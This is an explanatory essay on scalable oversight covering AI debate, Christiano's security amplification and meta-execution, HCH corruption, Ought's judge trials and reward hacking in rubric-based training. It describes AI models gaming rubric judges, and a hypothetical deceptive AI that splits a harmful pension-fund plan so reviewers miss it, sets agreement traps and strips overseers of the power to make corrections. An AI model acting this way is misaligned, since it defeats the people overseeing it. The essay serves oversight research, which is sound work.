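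People who felt more confident after a debate were right more often. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in the same analysis. But an overseer who counts only confident verdicts may lose this advantage once an AI has trained against the judge. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training the AI led people to accept wrong answers confidently.

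Weaker AI judges gained less from debate than people did. When the researchers planted no beliefs in them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably already had many of the facts.

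When there are several judges, they can also persuade each other. When the researchers combined people's separate verdicts by vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Requiring agreement was harmful for panels of three copies of one AI model. When most of the panel started with a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion.

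*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a fairer baseline called open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it actually reached. In the debates, a critic reads that answer and decides whether to agree. Weaker AI judges then mark the answer right or wrong. The experiments used 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles, and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Hearing only the advocate made judges more willing to agree, whether or not the answer was right. In three of the pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two, it didn't improve the verdicts.

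The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In both of the pairings that gained nothing, the judge checked less once a critic took part. When one judge heard only the advocate, it worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. When a critic was present, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. An opponent can therefore make a judge less careful, and a trustee might relax in the same way if she assumed that the opponent would catch any problem.

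On the programming problems, additional argument did not help as much as opposition. Adding a second advocate who had answered independently did not close the gap with debate, and a single critique helped as much as a longer exchange. However, the conditions for success are only a hypothesis because there were just five pairings, and none of the models had been trained to persuade its judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests what happens when models are trained to win a judge's votes. The critic's reward was the share of the votes that the other model lost. Without the critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable as training continued, but with it they stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters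 more than the two extra points, because an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

This worked only because the designers limited the critic to 150 words, which kept it from winning through length alone, as it had in the preliminary runs. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle objection.

With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors faster, but letting the model reply to the critic offset this. Replies had not helped in the experiments with untrained debaters, so they may matter only when debaters are trained against the judge. In other runs, the researchers used prompts intended to make the model misaligned, and training still raised accuracy, by more with a critic. But a prompted model is a poor stand-in for an AI that pursues a hidden aim of its own, and a mathematics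 problem gives such an AI little opportunity to use pity or framing.

In the pension fund, an opponent would be most useful against selective disclosure, because it could compare the desk's two hours with the one-hour limit. It could also give the count behind the percentage. It could point out that paying the bus driver on time doesn't require giving up reversals for everyone, though the trustee may accept this and still be moved by his story. But the opponent is also trying to persuade her, and it may be a copy of the AI it is arguing against. She should discount its eloquence too, and look up the two numbers herself.

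## Whether splitting a case up protects its judges

The bus driver's story could sway the trustee only because she read it. An AI has little room to use stories, framing or forty fluent pages on someone who answers one small question, such as how long the reversal desk takes to act. Paul Christiano hoped to build a general defence from this, by having people split up their questions so that they would be harder to fool as a group than any of them would be alone. He called the task of building such a group "security amplification".

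### Christiano's argument

By an attack, Christiano means a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are supposed to help. A clever argument for sabotaging the work would be an attack, and so would a threat. His argument has four premises:

1. An attack on a person needs some minimum complexity, A. A question as simple as "What time does the desk close?" can't corrupt anyone.
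2. People can split any question above some level F into strictly simpler ones, and can go on splitting until every piece is at or below F.
3. F is lower than A, so those last pieces are all safe.
4. If every member of the group behaves well, so does the group.

An input complex enough to corrupt one person then reaches the group only in pieces too simple to corrupt anyone. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than A. Researchers could then build a group out of such groups, and keep repeating this until attacks became too complex for anyone to find.

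In meta-execution, Christiano's procedure for splitting up a case, nobody reads the whole input. Each person gets a short message with references to things that other people have seen. For the pension fund, a reviewer might receive "a plan with the list of changes [x]", ask for the change that affects settlement, and then ask how long staff will have to reverse a trade. The reviewer gets the answer, "one hour", without reading the paragraph in which the AI presented it.

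The argument needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random, by whatever harmless methods occur to them. If µ(Q) is the probability that one attempt produces the question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. A question that turns up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits.

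Half the time, the person makes up a large question and then picks one of the N subquestions that would arise in answering it. The probability of a subquestion Q′ is therefore at least

Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers every large question Qᵢ that could lead to Q′. It follows that Q′ is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must drop about 5 bits of information about the original (2⁵ = 32). Put another way, someone who sees only the subquestion should have less than one chance in 32 of guessing where it came from.

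"How long does the desk take to act?" would easily meet the condition, because it could come from a staffing review, a complaint, an audit or many other enquiries. "May trades become final before the desk can act?" could hardly come from anything except a plan like this one, and it is also the question that exposes the harm. Failing the condition doesn't show that a question is dangerous, since a short question may be simple for other reasons, but the derivation no longer gives grounds for trusting it. The formula favours subquestions that reveal little about the whole, and a reviewer may need to know something about the whole to see what is wrong with it.

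Christiano wrote that there was no way the measure was the right definition, and that he expected to find a better one.

### How small a safe question would be

Premise 3, that the smallest pieces are safe, could be tested. Christiano estimated that one person making up a question every thirty seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people 2 million. He guessed that if they deliberately looked for attacks, they would find them ten to a thousand times as often as by random sampling. He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random questions contained an attack on a careful overseer, and said he would be surprised if they did. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, but didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

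In bits, the two figures are about 27 and 100. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts them into more familiar units:

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
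| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A low-bandwidth overseer works within limits like these. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, can read as much of the input as time allows, and can look at the answers to any subquestions. The trustee, who has a week, is even further from the low-bandwidth overseer.

Because the low-bandwidth overseer can receive only a limited set of inputs, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with the resulting table. At 200,000 inputs a year, going through all 10⁸ would take 500 person-years, which a large company could afford. Once the table was complete, an AI that controlled the inputs could get only the responses already recorded in it. But according to the essay, anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers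 could do it.

Christiano has offered informal evidence that a judge can reach a large conclusion from very little input. He played three rounds of a game, suggested by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says that it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the ears by the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at if the debaters still disagree. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. That would show that a judge can correctly conclude that the picture shows a cat after seeing at most one pixel, but the judge has the help of an honest opponent who has seen the whole picture and chooses where to disagree.

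The pension-fund plan is a similar example. "The desk takes two hours; trades become final after one" is ten words long, about the size that Christiano thought safe. A low-bandwidth overseer could perhaps read it and object, but somebody would first have to put the two facts together.

### A magic phrase, a compelling argument and a broken intuition

Christiano tried his idea on three imagined weaknesses. In the first, a person fails badly when they encounter a certain phrase, such as "not playing solitaire". To make the problem harder, he supposed that merely thinking of the phrase triggers the failure, and that nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out.

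Under meta-execution, a separate copy of the person handles each word of an incoming sentence and answers questions about it. The other copies can work out what the sentence means without reading its words in order, and they can vary their own wording at random. Instead of sending the fatal phrase directly, an attacker must find a situation in which the copies are likely to produce it themselves, despite this randomness. Christiano thought this would be considerably harder, but he conceded that the method can't save someone whose fatal phrase is as ordinary as "one more".

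The second weakness is the unreasonably compelling argument, which convinces a judge without giving her good grounds. Rearranging words does not help because somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument. The group would have to do even this abstractly, by deciding how to handle a question like "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" without unpacking all three. Christiano believed that people can find such procedures, at least slightly abstract ones, that are more accurate than their direct intuitions, but he regarded this as something to test.

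Christiano could not rule out an argument that remains convincing every time it is re-examined, and such an argument would defeat the scheme. Each round of amplification re-examines the judgement of the round before, so however many rounds there are, finding an attack could be no harder than finding that one argument.

The third weakness is an intuition that nobody can break down further. A person might answer a question within twenty seconds and be unable to say why, and a few such answers may be badly wrong. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational reply. An adversary could arrange a case so that the outcome depends on that one reply. Christiano suggested that the group could change the argument around the intuition to see whether it held up. If the intuition did hold up, he wasn't sure on what grounds to call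 it a weakness.

He described these discussions as informal. The first is the most convincing, because a magic phrase works through its exact wording, which meta-execution scrambles. The other two work through content that somebody must eventually judge. The persuasion that matters most to the trustee works in both ways. Splitting the case would remove the bus driver and the flattering percentage, but a false claim about how long the desk takes would survive as a short answer to a short question.

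### A group of well-behaved people

Under the pension-fund plan, the fund can lose the power to reverse its trades while all twelve reviewers remain honest, cooperative and careful. The plan is therefore not an attack on any of them in Christiano's sense, and only the fourth premise, that a group of well-behaved people behaves well, is relevant to it.

Christiano called that premise an important open question. He saw two ways it could fail. The group might do harm through a series of innocent steps, or it might favour certain patterns of thought because they spread well among its members, until those patterns began to pursue their own goals. He thought applying security amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably deal with the spreading patterns, but he had no good tools for analysing them. To avoid harm from innocent steps, he said, the people doing the splitting would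 have to understand which kinds of search cause trouble, and being sensible would not be enough.

Others have made the same point. One reader argued that meta-execution limits how far anyone can corrupt a single member but leaves the whole system quite vulnerable, because the system seems able to carry out any computation. Clerks who each move one symbol at a time could together run a harmful program without any clerk doing anything wrong. Another reader compared the approach to building a bureaucracy, which may not behave well even if all its agents do. A third observed that splitting a task is like programming, so whoever does it can introduce mistakes that no individual judge would have made.

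Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". Interest then seems to have faded. A reader who searched a forum where researchers had discussed these ideas found one passing reference to either term in three years.

In the original proposal, Christiano also wrote that security amplification could not directly protect an overseer from the AI that the overseer is training, which is the use that would matter most here. After each round, a trained model has to take over from the group, and the overseer needs a separate way of knowing what that model is doing. Security amplification was meant to remove weaknesses that come from the human, and it leaves those that training introduces, which would include a deceptive AI.

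### Knowledge that doesn't survive the split

Splitting a case up also makes its judges less competent, which Christiano openly accepts in his proposal. For example, if nobody may look at a whole French sentence, the group will translate it worse than one bilingual person would, because much of that person's skill works only on whole sentences. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and have to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano described the result as an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions.

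Wei Dai applied the example to the judges' good intentions. Knowing how to be helpful may be like knowing French, in that people can't write most of it down. They use it to read a request in context, consider who is asking and sense what that person would object to. If so, splitting the work into small pieces loses both the helper's skill and the judgement that keeps the helper on the user's side. The judges become too literal, and they may miss a sentence's second meaning because noticing ambiguity takes a good grasp of the language.

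For translation, Christiano answered that the group could consult outside sources, including human experts, and learn how to use them safely. Wei Dai replied that the problem would recur, because the group would have to learn from outsiders what being helpful involves. If it shows them large pieces, it risks corrupting them and then learning from them. If it shows them small pieces, they can't use their full knowledge either. He saw no way to learn such judgement safely.

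The two also disagreed about how bad the resulting mistakes would be. Wei Dai imagined telling an AI to make him money, and the AI breaking into his bank undetected without knowing that this was against his morals. Christiano classed that as a lack of competence. In his view, the AI would be working against its user only if it had kept the break-in secret because it expected him to object. He thought a competent system would probably avoid such mistakes, and that they weren't severe enough to stop the user from correcting the system afterwards.

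That reply is reasonable for a helper whose mistakes are random. It is weaker when a deceptive AI writes the proposals, because the AI can look for mistakes that literal-minded reviewers make and build its plan around them. It is weaker still if the plan removes the user's ability to make corrections, as the twelve changes do. A reviewer who sees ten words at a time also never gets the chance to feel the unease that an experienced trustee might feel on reading the whole plan.

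### One corrupted copy among many

In HCH, copies of a person answer one another's questions, so a copy that goes bad can affect the copies that rely on it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives this as the main argument against high-bandwidth oversight. The first copy may go bad by chance or because of something in its input, and can then pass the same corrupting message to others. The more copies a problem needs, the more likely it is that at least one goes bad.

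A large tree will contain many lapses even if each is unlikely. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In the tree of 1.1 billion copies who each work for a day, about 1,100 would feel that urge. A vote among copies can deal with random lapses, but not with an argument that corrupts every copy who reads it.

Udell, who examined the problem as part of a PhD programme in philosophy, asked what could convert a copy in this way. He considered political arguments, credible threats, and strings of text unlike anything people have ever thought of. He believed that choosing the person to copy carefully should deal with most political arguments, but threats worried him more. Suppose a copy runs a powerful search while working on a question, and the search returns a valid proof that somebody will torture many simulated versions of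 it unless it answers in a certain way. The copy might comply, and the copy above it would mistake an answer chosen to mislead for honest research.

One of Udell's remedies was to limit how much the copies can tell each other, since a message of 280 characters has far less room for a conversion than a book. But a reader pointed out that the first message need only prompt the copy above to ask a question whose answer carries the conversion a little further. A book of half a million characters would fit into about 1,800 such messages, so a cap on the length of each message gives weak protection if one person may read any number of them. The strict low-bandwidth scheme is safer in this respect because it limits everything a copy takes in, but that limit also prevents any copy from comparing twelve reviewers' notes.

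Udell also proposed a rulebook that would, for example, forbid open-ended searches and tell copies to decline political or decision-theoretic questions. This would limit the group to kinds of thinking that people have already survived. A critic asked what the group would do when an opponent posed such a question and the group needed an answer. Udell admitted that his reply on decision theory was inadequate.

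His readers disagreed about whether any of this requires an outside adversary. One thought that inputs built to fool a person probably won't turn up unless something powerful is looking for them. He was more concerned about self-correcting patterns of thought. If a copy departs a little from such a pattern, ordinary human tendencies steer the next copy back, so the pattern can take over a tree that nobody is attacking. Udell agreed, provided that nothing inside the tree starts to act as an adversary.

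Another reader asked about AIs outside HCH. Such an AI could search for an innocent-looking message that leads some part of HCH to produce a corrupting question, even if HCH avoided every dangerous search of its own. Udell answered that he had been assuming no such AI yet had access to HCH. That may be a fair assumption for research done in isolation, but an overseer judging a deceptive AI's proposals can't make it, because that AI supplies the input.

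### Ought's trials with human judges

Most of these claims can be tested, and Ought tried splitting cases up among human judges. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between the experts' two answers by the same procedure. Neither expert could misquote the review.

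This design had a real adversary, but Ought concluded only that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably. The researchers had hoped that participants would discover good strategies for asking questions as they played, but this didn't happen. One tree ran for more than two months and involved 42 subquestions, 195 assignments and 22 participants without producing a final answer. To finish at all, the researchers had the experts agree to explore one branch and concede the rest. The malicious expert could also win because a judge made a simple mistake, so the researchers planned to give each question to several people and take a vote.

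Ought (2020) then ran a simpler trial, which is still the most direct test of splitting an argument among human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At least four judges then rated each step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Ought counted a claim as endorsed only if every step passed.

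The 2,722 ratings gave these results, at the settings that endorsed most true claims while keeping at least 80% of endorsements correct:

| What each judge saw | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

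One false endorsement among 25 is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the ratings. With a different cut-off, the longer arguments got nine of the 25 false claims endorsed, and the method still rejected half of the true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and, on average, leaned towards believing what they read, even when it was false. The trial also couldn't show that longer arguments did better than a single step with quotations.

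In eight of the nine false endorsements, judges overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence. One false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the critic's pleasure that it was spreading. But the critic was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. No quotation could show that the critic hadn't linked this pleasure to the film's politics, so the second expert had nothing to quote.

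In other cases a quotation misled because it had lost its context. The phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, but the rest of the review made clear that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. In Ought's notation, the claim S is fairly likely given the quotation q alone (P(S | q) > 0.6), but very unlikely given the whole text t as well (P(S | q, t) < 0.1). The evidence that outweighs the quotation may be spread over 5,000 characters, while the rebuttal had room for 200.

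In this trial, people did argue for false claims, and other people argued back. But the arguments were written by staff who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they wrote only one for each claim instead of searching through many for one that these judges would pass. Ought raised the possibility that its experts were worse at supporting false claims than true ones. No one showed the arguments to judges who had read the full review, so the trial didn't test how a holistic verdict would have fared against the same deception.

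### Reducing a disagreement to one point

A newer approach splits only the part of a case that is in dispute. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong AI models had given different answers, one of them correct. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the other, the models worked together to find the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

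| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in ten of twelve combinations of models and question sets, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. It had the advantage when judges were weak, but debate did slightly better with stronger judges.

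Judges checking small points contributed little to these gains. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the judge seldom had a disagreement to settle. When the models agreed, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the accuracy of the models it was supposed to oversee. Always taking the first answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution, though an overseer may not know which model is stronger.

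No adversary took part in the study by Jiang and colleagues, who assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that both debate and their own method would be vulnerable to a dishonest model. They also warn of "agreement traps", in which the models settle on the same wrong answer. Two deceptive AIs, or two copies of one, could set such a trap deliberately, and a judge who accepts 605 of 607 agreements would almost never reject their answer. Debate at least keeps one side opposed to the proposal until the end, even if the judge can't always use that side's arguments.

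### What a judge is better off not seeing

Splitting up a case protects a judge by hiding misleading material from her, but it also hides the evidence she needs to spot a problem. A reviewer who gets only "one hour" from the settlement clause can't be misled by the mention of the bus driver, but she also can't notice the conflict with the desk's two hours. If an overseer shows her more of the plan so that she can notice the conflict, the AI also has more room to explain it away.

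The value of splitting a case depends on what else the AI can do. If it could win only by moving a judge to pity or wearing her down with volume, splitting would make its work much harder. But a deceptive AI that can also plan can instead give up persuasion and spread the harm across the pieces. Splitting makes that easier, because it guarantees that nobody reads the pieces together. Christiano's argument is about security against corrupting a judge, and it doesn't cover keeping her ignorant, which requires no complexity.

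The overseer has some choice about what to withhold. The AI can frame the plan and appeal to feeling mainly through its prose, while the plan's danger lies in a few plain facts. A fund could withhold the prose from the trustee and show her the facts together, as short answers to questions that she or her staff had written. This handles text as meta-execution does and adds a high-bandwidth judge at the end. The trustee would lose anything true she could have learned from the AI's explanation. She would also depend on whoever wrote the questions, and on the answers being true.

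*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggests that high-bandwidth oversight might serve as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited period, since the chance of corruption grows with the number of copies at work. One trustee judging one plan is about as limited as a task can be, so her exposure to persuasion is a smaller worry than it would be in a tree of a billion readers, any of whom could pass a bad idea upwards. That reassurance doesn't apply in training, where an AI may meet the same kind of judge millions of times.

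## Models trained against itemised and overall scores

Rubric training is the closest available experiment on how a model adapts to a judge that grades it repeatedly. Developers use it for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. An AI judge grades each answer against a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for that question, and training reinforces whatever scored higher. Researchers can then compare the trained and untrained models both by grading their answers against the checklist and by judging which answers are better overall. If the model has learned to exploit the itemised judgments, the two comparisons should give different results.

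### From a checklist to a reward

The usual formula appears in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge sets sᵢ to 1 if the answer fits the description and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = clip( Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ⁺ wᵢ ),

where Σ covers every criterion and Σ⁺ only those with positive weights. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. (In practice it matters only at the bottom, when the penalties outweigh everything else.)

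Suppose the pension fund asks an AI to assess the twelve changes and grades the assessment with a rubric. The rubric has one critical criterion, warning that staff won't be able to reverse a mistaken trade in time, which has a weight of 10. It also has ten easy criteria, such as defining settlement or recommending legal advice, with a weight of 2 each. The positive weights add up to 30. An assessment that gives the warning and meets four of the easy criteria scores (10 + 8)/30, or 0.60. An assessment that omits the warning but meets all ten easy criteria scores 20/30, or 0.67. Training would favour the second assessment, although a trustee who relied on it might approve a harmful plan.

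*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. The marks for meeting a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet, so a model that can't reliably spot the danger gains more by learning to add definitions and disclaimers. A penalty can help, but only if whoever wrote the rubric foresaw the fault.

Another way to combine the verdicts is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if every criterion in it is met. Suppose the warning forms one group with the four easy criteria that the first assessment met, and the other six easy criteria form a second group. The first assessment still earns 18/30, or 0.60, but the second now earns 12/30, or 0.40. Adding the warning to the second assessment would raise its reward by 0.60 instead of 0.33. A third method is to show the judge the whole checklist and ask for one overall score.

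### Errors in checking and omissions from the checklist

A rubric reward can mislead because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the answers, but its grades weren't used as rewards.

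To measure checking errors, the researchers took the criteria for which a model had gained credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that never made them, or accepted the right topic in place of the right statement. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

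To study omissions, the researchers compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Excluding ties, the counts are 373 and 355 of 432 prompts. On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

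A likely explanation is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims also rose. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a correlation and did not test whether the balance of the rubrics caused it.

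The two kinds of judgment may differ less than the reversal suggests. The judges without a rubric still had to score completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. Their instructions also told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is sensible for medicine but counts against the habit that training had produced. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the reversal was much weaker. Rubric judges preferred the trained model on 487 of 718 prompts (68%), and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one on 407 (57%).

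### Changing only how the verdicts are combined

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect of adding up the verdicts by changing only how they combine into a reward, while keeping the criteria and training method fixed. Its main experiments train Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical questions. Afterwards DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had given no rewards in training, graded the answers on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. "Coverage" uses detailed criteria for each question, like those in the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" uses physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

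| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a fault that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the usual sum of itemised scores raised coverage by 5.5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury an emergency referral in a verbose answer. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking for one overall score recovered nearly 40%.

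Several simpler remedies failed. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria while also removing credit for formatting and duplicates left it at 25.3. With a heavier weight, the model loses more marks for missing a criterion, but it can still make them up on other criteria.

The incentive existed before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised the reward by 1.1 points, so that 0.9-point drop was within the noise. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item without analysis lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

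These results don't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The model trained on the sum then scored 34.2 for appropriateness, about the same as grouping achieved. None of the combinations in the table came close to the untrained model's 54.1. Group scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

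The effect also varies by subject. Training on the sum lowered a separate appropriateness score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not explain why writing improved. In science, grouping the original criteria or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, whereas rewriting the groups recovered 7.5.

### Varying the criteria during training

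A model can also exploit a rubric because its criteria stay the same throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, periodically grade them on other questions. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

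The proposed remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion counts every time. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. With about half of the criteria removed, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% with the full rubric. Removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none. The remedy slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

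Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Treating them as one block raises that chance to 50%, and in Yang and colleagues' runs block removal gave better results than removing criteria one by one. Neither approach penalises a fault that the list omits.

A single overall score has the opposite weakness, because it gives little information about any one criterion. If a story's plot improves while its characters get worse, the score may not move. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of credit assignment, meaning that the reward doesn't show which part of an answer earned it. In the medical experiments, when the researchers rewrote each checklist as one description with a single pass-or-fail verdict, about two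 thirds of the sets of answers to the same question received identical rewards, which left training nothing to learn from in those sets. A deceptive AI that relied on such verdicts for feedback would likewise learn less from each attempt, although a verdict with written reasons would restore much of that information.

Motwani and colleagues have a fixed copy of the untrained model compare stories in pairs on one criterion at a time. They add a new criterion every 100 training steps and give it half the total weight. They chose that interval because, when they trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps, performance on that criterion kept improving but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

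With the changing criteria, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators then compared its stories with the untrained model's and preferred the trained model's overall in 70.5% of cases. Training on itemised judgments can therefore produce work that people prefer as a whole, at least in fiction and when the model doesn't exploit the judge much before the criteria change.

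### Which judge the model trained against

Mahmoud and colleagues' model was trained to satisfy the rubric, but not to satisfy judges working without one, so their reversal does not show that an overall judge is harder to exploit. A score tends to look more reliable simply because no model has been trained to raise it, which is why an overseer might keep one verdict out of training.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two scores each equal an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and both errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If someone picks the answer with the highest first score out of 1,000, that score will be about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above average. Half of that is real quality and half is lucky error. The answer's second score will average 2.3, which matches its true quality. The first score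 looks inflated only because it was used to pick the answer. The two scores are equally good measures, and picking by the second would have reversed the result.

In this model, the chosen answer is still better than average. Quality falls only if the ways of raising the score also make answers worse, as length did in medicine. The model therefore explains why the optimised score looks inflated, but not why the untrained answers were better.

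Judges working from a checklist also detected the damage, provided they hadn't been used in training. The stronger judge in the experiments on removing criteria graded item by item and still detected the decline. Appropriateness is also a checklist score, based on roughly two criteria per question. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel missed the problem when it used the rubric because the rubric gave the problem so little weight. A different checklist might have detected it without any overall judgment.

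The reverse test would be to train a model against an overall judge and then check its answers item by item. The medical run with one score for the whole checklist comes close. Its appropriateness score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 36.7, so the model had learned to satisfy an overall judge at the expense of good answers. That loss was about 17 points, compared with 28 for the run trained on the sum. When the model was twice the size, training on the overall score again gave a much better result than training on the sum (47.6 against 29.5), but the result was still below that of the untrained model.

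Hardly any of this loss appeared when Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, graded answers against the physicians' criteria. The model trained on an overall score got 77.8, compared with 78.0 for the untrained model and 69.8 for the model trained on the summed reward. Doubao-lite tends to score long answers higher than DeepSeek does, which may be why its scores for both trained models are so high. In any case, an overseer who had checked the model trained on an overall score with a similar judge would have found nothing wrong.

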